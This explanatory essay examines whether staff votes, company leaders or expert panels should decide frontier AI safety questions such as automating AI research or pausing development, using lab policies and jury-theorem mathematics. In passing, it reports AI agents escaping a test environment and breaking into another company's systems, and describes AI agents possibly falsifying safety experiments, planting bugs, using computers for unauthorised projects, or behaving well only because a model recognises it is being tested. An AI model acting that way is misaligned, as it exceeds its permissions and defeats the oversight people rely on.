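# Should Staff Votes, Leaders or Experts Decide High-Stakes AI Safety Questions?

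## What are the decisions, and who makes them now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the leading frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Each publishes a safety policy that describes how it decides whether a system may go ahead. The policy also sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company must take stronger precautions or make a report. The harms at issue reach far beyond the companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

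Outsiders would bear most of that damage, so people disagree about who should make the decisions. Company leaders make them today, with some supervision from their boards. The decisions could instead go to a vote of employees, a panel of experts, or a group of ordinary citizens who had studied the question. Choosing among these options requires asking both who is likely to decide well and who has the right to decide, and the answers may differ.

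### Two decisions

One decision is whether to let AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, with little or no human labour. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for when a company has handed over most of this work. Under the test, AI agents have automated most of the research if the company's productivity would suffer more from no longer using them in its software research than from laying off half of its software engineers and researchers.

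Clymer and colleagues describe two groups of dangers. With fewer people doing the work, AI agents with their own goals could falsify safety experiments, plant bugs or use the company's computers for unauthorised projects without anyone noticing. Progress could also become too fast for safety testing and governments to keep up, since officials may not know what a company is running internally. They call rapid self-improvement speculative, but the handover is well under way. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed the acceleration threshold in its own policy by November 2026.

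The other decision is whether to slow down, either by pausing development for a time or by pacing it, which means deliberately controlling its speed. OpenAI did some of both in August 2026. In July its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early tests then suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run for longer. The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

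### The factual part and the value part

Whether Astra had crossed the threshold was a question of fact. One test in the framework is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had evidence on this from expert-led tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Whether the safeguards would hold is also a question of fact, but a harder one, because it concerns attacks nobody has tried yet.

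How much risk to accept, and on whose behalf, is a value judgment. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber assistance, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Other layers of protection back up these refusals. But further measurement of the refusal rate can't show whether 91.5% is enough, because that depends on how bad the remaining misuse would be and what the world gains from the release.

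Two people can agree on every fact and still decide differently. Suppose both put the chance that the safeguards fail at 1%. Going ahead when it is unsafe is a missed danger, and stopping when it is safe is a false alarm. Suppose also that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. One person thinks a missed danger would be 50 times as bad. Going ahead then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and stopping has an expected harm of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so this person goes ahead. The other thinks a missed danger would be 200 times as bad. The expected harm of going ahead is then 0.01 × 200 = 2, and that of stopping is still 0.99, so this person stops.

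Some definitions that look technical also involve value choices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe. The company's own framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. No one can use evidence about a model to determine which threshold is right.

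The mathematical case for voting applies only to questions that have correct answers. It rests on jury theorems, which are results about how likely a group vote is to be correct, given assumptions about the voters. These theorems start from each voter's competence, the probability that the voter judges a yes-or-no question correctly, and that probability does not exist if no answer is correct. "Will these safeguards withstand attack for a year?" has a correct answer, but "Is a 1% risk worth running?" has one only if moral questions have true answers, as some philosophers hold. Even then, nobody could check a voter's past record on moral questions. A vote on the acceptable level of risk may still be fair, but its defenders have to argue from fairness rather than from jury theorems.

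A vote on "should we pause?" combines two questions: whether the safeguards would fail, and whether the risk is worth running. Suppose 55 of 100 employees believe the safeguards would fail, but 15 of those 55 think the risk is worth running anyway. If those 15 vote against a pause along with the 45 other employees, the pause loses 60 to 40. Someone who saw only the result could wrongly conclude that most staff trust the safeguards.

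Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes furthest in separating the parts on paper. Its Risk Reports must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and separately explain whether the benefits justify it. However, the same two people make the final decision on both.

### Four kinds of power

A person or group can hold four kinds of power over decisions like these. Advising means giving a view that the decision-maker may reject. Deciding means settling the matter. Vetoing means blocking or reversing a decision, and doesn't necessarily include the power to choose what happens instead. Being informed means learning of the decision and the reasons for it.

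The others depend on the last, even though it sounds the weakest. Staff who see only a redacted report cannot give good advice on what the redactions cover, and a board that hears of a decision after the fact can reverse it but not prevent it. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By that account, the government knew of the delay because OpenAI chose to mention it.

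"Let the staff vote" is therefore an incomplete proposal. The vote could advise the chief executive, bind the company, or act as a veto once it reaches a quota, which is the share of votes needed to trigger an action such as stopping.

### The written chain at each company

Anthropic's policy (version 3.4, July 2026) and OpenAI's (version 2, April 2025) name the people who decide, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) mostly does not.

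| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal subject experts, who draft the Risk Report | Company teams compile test results; the Safety Advisory Group judges them | Internal and outside experts "as needed" |
| Who recommends | No separate body; staff and usually some outsiders comment | Safety Advisory Group | No body named |
| Who signs off | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or the CEO's designee | "The appropriate governance function" |
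| Role of the board | Receives the decision; must approve it in one special case | May reverse the decision | Not stated |
| Role of staff | Comment on the report; report breaches | Request a summary; raise concerns | Not stated |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decides jointly with the CEO. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve if "marginal risk" is a major part of the argument for going ahead, meaning the company reasons that its models add little to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway. In other cases, the board and the Trust receive the report, the decision and the staff's comments afterwards.

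Anthropic's employees have the fullest written role of the three workforces. The company must ask for internal comments on weak methods and missing evidence, and those comments go to the CEO before the decision. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, to more than one recipient, and the board gets a quarterly summary. But staff access to the evidence has narrowed. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give the unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. The company now promises that version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some material.

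OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company leaders who recommend what safeguards a system needs and whether to release it. Its independence is limited, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, appoints the chair, who has the last word inside the group, and can act without the group. Under the company's framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The chief executive's powers expressly include accepting whatever risk remains, so one person judges how much risk is acceptable unless the board steps in. Rank-and-file employees may see a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive material. They have a channel for complaints about breaches, but nobody is formally required to ask for their view.

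It is also less clear than it was who assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) followed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and named research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks, who all report to its head of safety.

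Google DeepMind's framework covers governance in a single paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but assigns none of them to a named body. Google's yearly report on responsible AI (Google, 2026) adds some detail: a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council brings together Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment. The framework describes no way for a Google DeepMind researcher who thinks a system is unsafe to comment, complain or see the evidence.

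None of the three policies gives employees a vote or a veto.

The policies also differ in what they require once AI can do the research by itself. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards before outside release and high-risk internal use, but explicitly not for further development. Anthropic promises to publish reports and get an outside review, but declines to commit unilaterally to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

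OpenAI's halt rule looks the strictest, but it leaves a great deal to whoever decides when the safeguards are good enough. The same wording applies to Critical cyber ability, so events in August 2026 gave some idea of how the rule works. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller runs under tighter controls and then found its own safeguards sufficient. Neither of its two announcements names the person or body that made those judgments.

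### Why one company's choice depends on its rivals

A company that slows down alone is set back by the delay, while the danger from its competitors' systems remains. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this problem using the standard model from game theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows, it gets 0 and the racer gets 4. Each company does better by racing whether its rival races (1 against 0) or slows (4 against 3), so both race and end with 1 each, though both would prefer 3. Employees who signed the 2026 petition Pacing the Frontier gave this pressure as the reason no company could slow by itself. American companies and officials also cite the fear of losing the lead to China.

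Racing ahead alone might instead be so dangerous to the racer that it is worth 2 rather than 4. A company would then do better by slowing if its rival slows (3 against 2), but still do better by racing if its rival races. Each company would willingly slow down if it could be sure the other would too, so the companies would need a way to check on each other more than they would need someone to punish cheating.

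All three policies take rivals' behaviour into account. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The company replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now promises to delay only when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards. In a close race against a careless rival, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing, and Anthropic (2026) notes in its log of changes that it remains free to do so. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google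 DeepMind writes that some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August shows that a company can stop part of its work without waiting for the others, but it is little evidence about a six-month pause. No rival followed. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So whoever decides about a pause, whether a chief executive or a thousand voting employees, must also predict what competitors will do. That is a factual question, and knowing how one's own models work doesn't help much in answering it.

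## When does a majority vote beat the best expert?

A company could put a factual question, such as whether a model's safeguards will hold for a year, to its best specialist or to a staff vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which shows that the vote can be the better choice even if no single voter is very reliable.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem rests on four assumptions:

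- The question has two possible answers, and exactly one is correct.
- All voters have the same competence, p.
- That competence is above one half, so each voter does better than a coin toss.
- The voters are independent, so one voter's error makes another's no more likely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states that, under the theorem's assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group keeps growing.

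For a group of n voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and the sum starts at the smallest possible majority. pᵏ is the chance that k particular voters are right, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that everyone else is wrong. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right.

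Take three voters with a competence of 0.6. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, a little better than one person alone. The gain builds up slowly:

| Number of voters | Majority is right, competence 0.6 | Majority is right, competence 0.45 |
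|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.425 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.367 |
| 41 | 0.903 | 0.259 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.156 |

If each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of being right, about 61 will be right on average. A majority needs only 51, so the group goes wrong only if 50 or fewer voters are right, about 11 below the average.

If competence is 0.45, a majority vote does worse than a single voter. On average, only about 45 of the 101 voters will be right, so the majority is wrong 84% of the time, compared with 55% for a single voter. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to reach whichever answer each member is more likely to choose.

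People can do worse than a coin toss when the evidence misleads them. Suppose an AI model behaves well in safety tests only because it recognises them as tests. Most employees who study the results carefully will wrongly conclude that it is safe. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann report an argument that such incompetence cannot last, since voters who become aware of it can reverse their judgments. But voters first have to find out that they were wrong, and on questions about rare disasters they may not find out until the disaster happens.

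The theorem implies that a majority vote of a thousand employees, each with a 60% chance of being right, would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. No real workforce is that reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests treating theorems with this conclusion as arguments against their own premises. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because colleagues read the same reports and talk to each other.

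### How many voters does it take to match an expert?

Suppose a specialist has a competence of 0.9 and the other employees have 0.6. A majority of 39 employees is right with probability 0.898, just short of the specialist. A majority of 41 reaches 0.903, so 41 is the smallest group that does better. (Forty would do no better than 39 if a coin toss settled ties.)

The number of voters needed to match the specialist depends heavily on how good the voters are. It takes 41 people, a tiny share of a large AI company's workforce, if their competence is 0.6, but more than 160 if it is 0.55.

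A company can also ask several specialists. A majority of five people with a competence of 0.8 is right with probability 0.942, which beats both the single specialist and the 41 employees. Matching that panel would take 61 employees at 0.6. A small panel of good judges can therefore compete with a much larger vote, provided its members also judge independently.

Adding weaker voters can make a group less accurate if every vote counts equally. A committee of the specialist and two employees at 0.6 is right if the specialist is right and at least one employee agrees (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), or if the specialist is wrong and both employees are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036). The total is 0.792, which is worse than the specialist's 0.9 alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an extreme case in which each new voter is so much weaker than the last that a very large group does no better than a coin toss.

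Whether a larger group is more reliable therefore depends on how the company picks its voters. If it starts with its best people and works downwards, adding voters may make the group less reliable. But a larger group is more reliable when voters are drawn at random from a pool in which everyone is more likely than not to judge correctly, according to a result that Dietrich and Spiekermann credit to Berend and Sapir (2005).

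### How much should an expert's vote count?

The committee of three did badly because its two weaker members could outvote the specialist. A better rule keeps everyone's vote but gives the specialist's more weight. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984), among others, worked out the best rule, which gives each voter a weight that depends on their competence.

The weights follow from how strongly each vote supports an answer. Suppose that the safeguards are as likely to fail as to hold before anyone votes, that both kinds of error are equally bad, and that each voter is as good at recognising safeguards that will fail as safeguards that will hold. A voter with competence p then says "fail" with probability p if the safeguards will fail, and with probability 1 − p if they will hold. A vote for "fail" is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely if the safeguards will fail as if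 they will hold.

When the voters are independent, these ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each person's vote gets the weight

w = log(p/(1 − p)),

and the side with the larger total wins. With natural logarithms, a competence of 0.6 gives a weight of log(1.5) = 0.405, and 0.9 gives log(9) = 2.197. At 0.5 the weight is zero, because the vote carries no information. At 0.45 it is −0.201, so a vote for "fail" counts slightly in favour of "hold". If everyone is equally competent, everyone gets the same weight, and the best rule is a simple majority.

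The specialist's vote has a weight of 2.197 and each ordinary vote has a weight of 0.405, so the specialist's vote is worth about 5.4 ordinary votes. If the specialist votes "fail" and five employees vote "hold", the employees have a combined weight of 2.027 and lose. With a sixth employee, they have 2.433 and win.

If the safeguards will fail, the chance that the specialist predicts failure and all five employees predict success is 0.9 × 0.4⁵ = 0.00922. If the safeguards will hold, the chance of those same predictions is 0.1 × 0.6⁵ = 0.00778. So the probability that the specialist is right is 0.00922/(0.00922 + 0.00778), or 54%. With six employees disagreeing, it falls to 44%.

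A weighted vote can be more accurate than either the expert or the crowd. Suppose the specialist votes with 40 employees who are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right about 92% of the time. The best weights raise this to about 95%, because the specialist can settle close votes but cannot override a clear majority.

To use these weights, however, a company has to know each person's competence, which it would usually estimate by scoring their past answers. Even a fairly good record leaves a lot of doubt. Someone who answered 18 of 20 comparable questions correctly has an estimated competence of 0.9, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. That person should outvote two employees with a competence of 0.6 if the low end is right, and eight if the high end is.

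High-stakes safety questions rarely provide even 20 scores. If a company stops, nobody learns whether going ahead would have been safe, so a false alarm may never show up in anyone's record. If it goes ahead and nothing happens, those who predicted trouble may still have been right about the danger. When disasters are rare, someone who always predicts that nothing will go wrong can build an excellent record before the first failure.

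Companies could judge competence by job title, qualifications or confidence, but these may be poor guides. They could also measure how often each person agrees with other voters, since independent people who are usually right tend to agree. This fails when voters share a mistake, because anyone who avoids it looks incompetent. The philosopher David Estlund, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, accepts that some people judge better than others but opposes giving them sole power, arguing that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. If a company can't tell which employees have better judgement, equal votes are a sensible choice. Experts may still deserve more weight, but a company needs evidence of their accuracy on this kind of question to justify it.

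### Does diversity beat ability?

Another argument for including more people is that they think differently. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page (2004) compared teams of simple computer programs and concluded that "diversity trumps ability". The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013) used their work to argue for democracy, saying that a more inclusive discussion can be expected to produce smarter results than one limited to supposedly smarter people.

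Hong and Page's programs looked for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every program had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. It stopped when none of the three helped. Teams worked in relay, with each program starting where the last one stopped, until no program could improve the result. With step lengths of up to 12, teams of the ten best programs reached an average of 92.56, while teams of ten chosen at random reached 94.53. The best programs tended to use similar steps, so they stopped in the same places.

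*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which two weaker solvers together do better than two copies of the best one. Suppose there are four possible solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and a search is equally likely to start at any of them. Solver A can improve 25 to 50 and 75 to 100, but gets stuck at 50. Solver B can only improve 50 to 75. Solver C can only improve 25 to 50. Working alone, A averages 75 points, and B and C average 68.75 each. Two copies of A still average 75, because both get stuck at 50. B and C together average 81.25, and A and B together always reach 100.

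Hong and Page also proved that, with large enough numbers of solvers and under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen team does better than a team of the top performers. They assumed that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that one solver is the best on average, and that whenever one solver is stuck, some other solver can improve the result.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem was wrong as written, because it fails if two solutions can have equal value, and trivial once corrected. To see why it is trivial, suppose there are six kinds of solver. Fifty solvers drawn at random will almost certainly include all six kinds, which the theorem assumes always succeed together. The best fifty out of 10,000 will almost certainly all be copies of the single best kind, which the theorem assumes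 sometimes fails, and extra copies don't help. Real job applicants aren't identical copies, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. Teams chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the typical random team.

Page replied in a comment at the end of The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*. He accepted that the published proof omitted the assumption about equal values, but said ties have zero probability when values are random. He described the theorem as an extreme case, meant to show that a random team could beat the best, and cited the simulation as evidence that this also happens under weaker conditions. He titled the comment "Ability Can Trump Diversity (It also may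 not)", a much weaker claim than the original slogan.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) give the best defence of the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. In their rerun, random teams of nine won on 97.6% of 1,000 random circles. They also answered Thompson's point about randomness. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares the order of the steps, so it treats a program with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2. When Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones.

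But Grim and colleagues also found a serious limit. A program's success on one random circle doesn't predict its success on the next, so the "best" programs are the luckiest. Expertise should carry over to new problems of the same type, so they made the circles smoother by giving neighbouring points similar values. Skill then did carry over, and beyond a certain smoothness the teams of top performers won, though by small margins. Giving the programs a wider choice of steps put the random teams ahead again. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when diversity beats ability, or whether it does.

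The theorem cannot support a yes-or-no staff vote, as *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) argues against Landemore. Suppose one of two options is right and the other is wrong. The theorem assumes that some solver can improve on the wrong option, which here means moving to the right one. That solver also stays with the right option when starting there, so it always finds the best answer. But the theorem also assumes that no solver can always do this.

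Different ways of thinking may still help when there are only two options, but showing this requires a different model. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated groups that used various clues to judge which of two options was better. Diversity mattered more under some conditions, and ability mattered more under others.

Hong and Page's idea fits better with the work that comes before a vote, such as looking for ways around a safeguard. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases, but defends the "baton-passing" behind it, in which one person makes progress where another got stuck. A security specialist may find a flaw, and a biologist may then use it to work out a realistic misuse scenario that neither would have found alone. For that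 kind of search, a company has reason to add people who use different methods from its top experts, even if they would score lower on a test.

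## What do bias and shared information do to a vote?

A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it cannot make the votes independent, because the voters may all have read the same misleading report and so make the same mistake. Shared evidence of this kind is one common cause of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared ways of thinking, such as a common method, and shared circumstances that affect people's judgement without bearing on the question, such as noise or heat.

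In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them from talking to each other. If the banks' accounts look healthier than the banks are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. Anyone who knew the truth and saw the first few advisers get it wrong would expect the next one to get it wrong too.

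### The effective number of votes

Correlation, written r, is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in any one pair. If two voters each have a competence of 0.6 and one of them is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 40% to 46%. But the effects of such small correlations add up in a large group.

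Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, set out the calculation, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. Suppose that n voters all have competence p and that every pair has correlation r. The share of voters who are right is p on average, and its variance measures how far it strays from p. Each voter contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total number of correct votes, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share:

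variance = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r).

A group of m independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r),

which is the effective number of votes. For 1,000 voters with a correlation of 0.1, it is 1,000/(1 + 99.9) = 9.9, so they carry about as much information as ten independent voters. The first 100 voters are already worth 9.2, and the other 900 add less than one. However large the group becomes, it can never be worth more than 1/r, which here is ten. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar result for numerical estimates.

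If 1,000 voters each have a 60% chance of being right and vote independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. If their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, according to an approximation from Bertalanič and Fortuna, which is well below a specialist's 90%. By the same approximation, no number of these voters could match the specialist unless their correlation was below about 0.025.

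Like competence, correlation among employees is hard to measure without a long record of scored answers, but it is easier to measure among AI models. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small language model debate difficult multiple-choice questions, and the copies' answers were only about as varied as those of 1.2 independent models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used correlations measured between different families of models to estimate that a majority vote among an unlimited number of models, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong 4% to 18% of the time. People may well be less alike than language models, so these figures show how much correlation can limit a vote's accuracy, but not how much it does so for a company's staff.

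### How much correlation can a majority stand?

Krishna Ladha studied this question in a series of papers in the 1990s. His 1992 theorem, as Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state it in *More, better or different?*, gives a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the majority is right:

P ≥ d²/(σ² + d²).

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. With 1,000 voters who each have a 0.6 probability of being right, d is 600 − 500 = 100. If their votes are independent, σ² is 240 and the majority is right at least 97.7% of the time. A correlation of 0.01 between votes raises σ² to 2,638 and lowers this minimum to 79.1%. A correlation of 0.1 raises σ² to 24,216 and lowers the minimum to 29.2%, which is no use because it is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

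The majority may do much better than this minimum, because the average competence and the correlation between pairs don't determine its accuracy. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) makes this point in general terms, and an example with two companies shows how large the difference can be. At the first, staff have a competence of 0.755 on half of all questions and 0.445 on the other half. At the second, staff competence is 0.87 on a quarter of questions and 0.51 on the rest. Both workforces have an average competence of 0.6 and a correlation of about 0.1.

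As the first company adds voters, its majority becomes almost certain to be right on half the questions and wrong on the other half, so its accuracy approaches 50%. The second company's accuracy approaches 100%, but slowly. With 1,001 voters, its majority is right about 80% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that the majority in a very large group is wrong as often as shared circumstances push voters' competence below one half. If they never do, correlation only slows the rise in accuracy towards 100%. The effective number of votes therefore measures how steady the vote share is and is only a rough guide to accuracy.

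Correlation between votes also does less harm when it stays within small groups. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends Ladha's work and proves that a large group can still approach certainty of being right if the average correlation between two voters falls towards zero as the group grows. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a correlation of 0.3 with 20 teammates and none with anyone else. The effective number of votes is 1,000/(1 + 20 × 0.3) = 143, and it keeps rising as the company adds teams. But if everyone relies on one company-wide report, the votes of new teams are correlated with everyone else's too.

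Negative correlation, where one voter's error makes another's less likely, helps the majority reach the right answer. Suppose exactly two of three voters are right on every question, and each is equally likely to be the one who is wrong. Each voter is right two thirds of the time, yet the majority is always right. With three independent voters of the same accuracy, the majority would be right 74% of the time. A company might get some of this benefit by choosing reviewers who tend to overlook different things.

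### When everyone sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's theorem describes an unusual kind of jury, in which each new juror brings new evidence, as if each had inspected the crime scene from a different angle. Real jurors all see the same evidence in court, so adding jurors doesn't add evidence.

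In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. The ideal interpretation of the evidence is the conclusion a perfect reasoner would draw from it. The evidence is misleading if that conclusion is wrong, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching the ideal interpretation, and the jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence are independent. Dietrich and List prove that, as the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal interpretation approaches 1, so the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

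Suppose a company's safety report is misleading one time in five, and each employee has a 70% chance of interpreting it correctly. An employee can be right by correctly reading a sound report (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) or by misreading a misleading one (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), which makes 0.62 in total. For a group, the 70% is replaced by the chance that a majority reads the report correctly:

| Number of voters | Majority reads the report correctly | Majority is right |
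|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.670 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.753 |
| 101 | over 0.999 | 0.800 |

Even a million voters would be right only 80% of the time, the same as one perfect reader of the report. Better evidence could raise accuracy above 80%, which adding voters cannot do. If three teams ran separate tests, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being misleading, the majority of the three results would be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

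Dietrich and List also show that a unanimous vote may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, and that the report staff rely on is misleading one time in five, whether the system is safe or dangerous. If a very large staff votes unanimously that the system is safe, the chance that it is dangerous is still 0.1 × 0.2/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.7%. A company that wanted this chance below 1% could not achieve that with a staff vote based on that report. In a large enough group, a 70% majority would be just as informative as a unanimous vote, because either result shows only whether the report indicates that the system is safe or dangerous.

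The limit is less strict if employees know things that the report leaves out. An engineer who has seen a safeguard fail in daily work has separate evidence, which a vote can take into account. The limit is strictest for staff who know a system only through the company's account of it.

### Large crowds are fallible but better than small groups

Dietrich and Spiekermann extend this argument from shared evidence to every common cause. What they call the "problem" that a group faces includes the true answer and everything that influences more than one voter. Their theorem has two premises:

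- **New Independence:** for a given problem, the voters are independent.
- **New Competence:** all voters have the same competence on a given problem, and across problems this competence is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by that amount. A competence of 0.7, for example, must be at least as common as 0.3.

They conclude that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, except in a few special cases where they are equally reliable. But even the largest group remains fallible unless voters are competent on every problem. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the proportion of problems that are "easy" (competence is above one half) plus half the proportion on which competence is exactly one half.

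In one of their illustrations, each voter's chance of being right is 1 on 10% of problems, 0.8 on 20%, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on 20%, 0.2 on 10% and 0 on 5%. A single voter is right 57% of the time, a majority of three 58.7% and a majority of 101 64.7%. No majority can do better than 65%, because voters are more likely to be right than wrong on only 65% of the problems.

Dietrich and Spiekermann needed a new competence premise because Condorcet's two main assumptions, that voters are competent and that their errors are independent, are hard to satisfy together. Across all their forecasts, the economists in their example are probably right more often than wrong, and so competent, but their errors are correlated because some years bring misleading data. Looking only at late 2007, with its particular data and theories, removes the correlation from those shared influences, but the economists were not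 competent in that period. Describing the question in more detail therefore makes independence more plausible and competence less plausible.

A jury theorem needs more than votes that are independent under the detailed description and voters who are competent under the broad one. Dietrich and Spiekermann show this with voters who have a competence of 0.99 on half the problems and 0.49 on the other half. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it gets all the easy problems right and all the difficult ones wrong. This case violates the New Competence condition because voters often have a competence of 0.49 but never 0.51.

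The case for larger groups therefore depends on how often most voters are misled. For routine questions about familiar systems, a company could check this against past results. That is much harder for systems with new abilities, which are the ones most likely to raise the question of a pause. The theorem still gives companies a reason to train their staff. Raising each voter's chance of being right on a difficult problem from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes any one person's vote, but it moves the majority in a very large group from almost always wrong to almost always right.

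### Bias

A vote can also fail even when voters are independent and do well on average. In a survey chapter on jury theorems, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that one answer is often easier to recognise than the other, as guilt may be easier to detect than innocence. A bias towards one answer has a similar effect.

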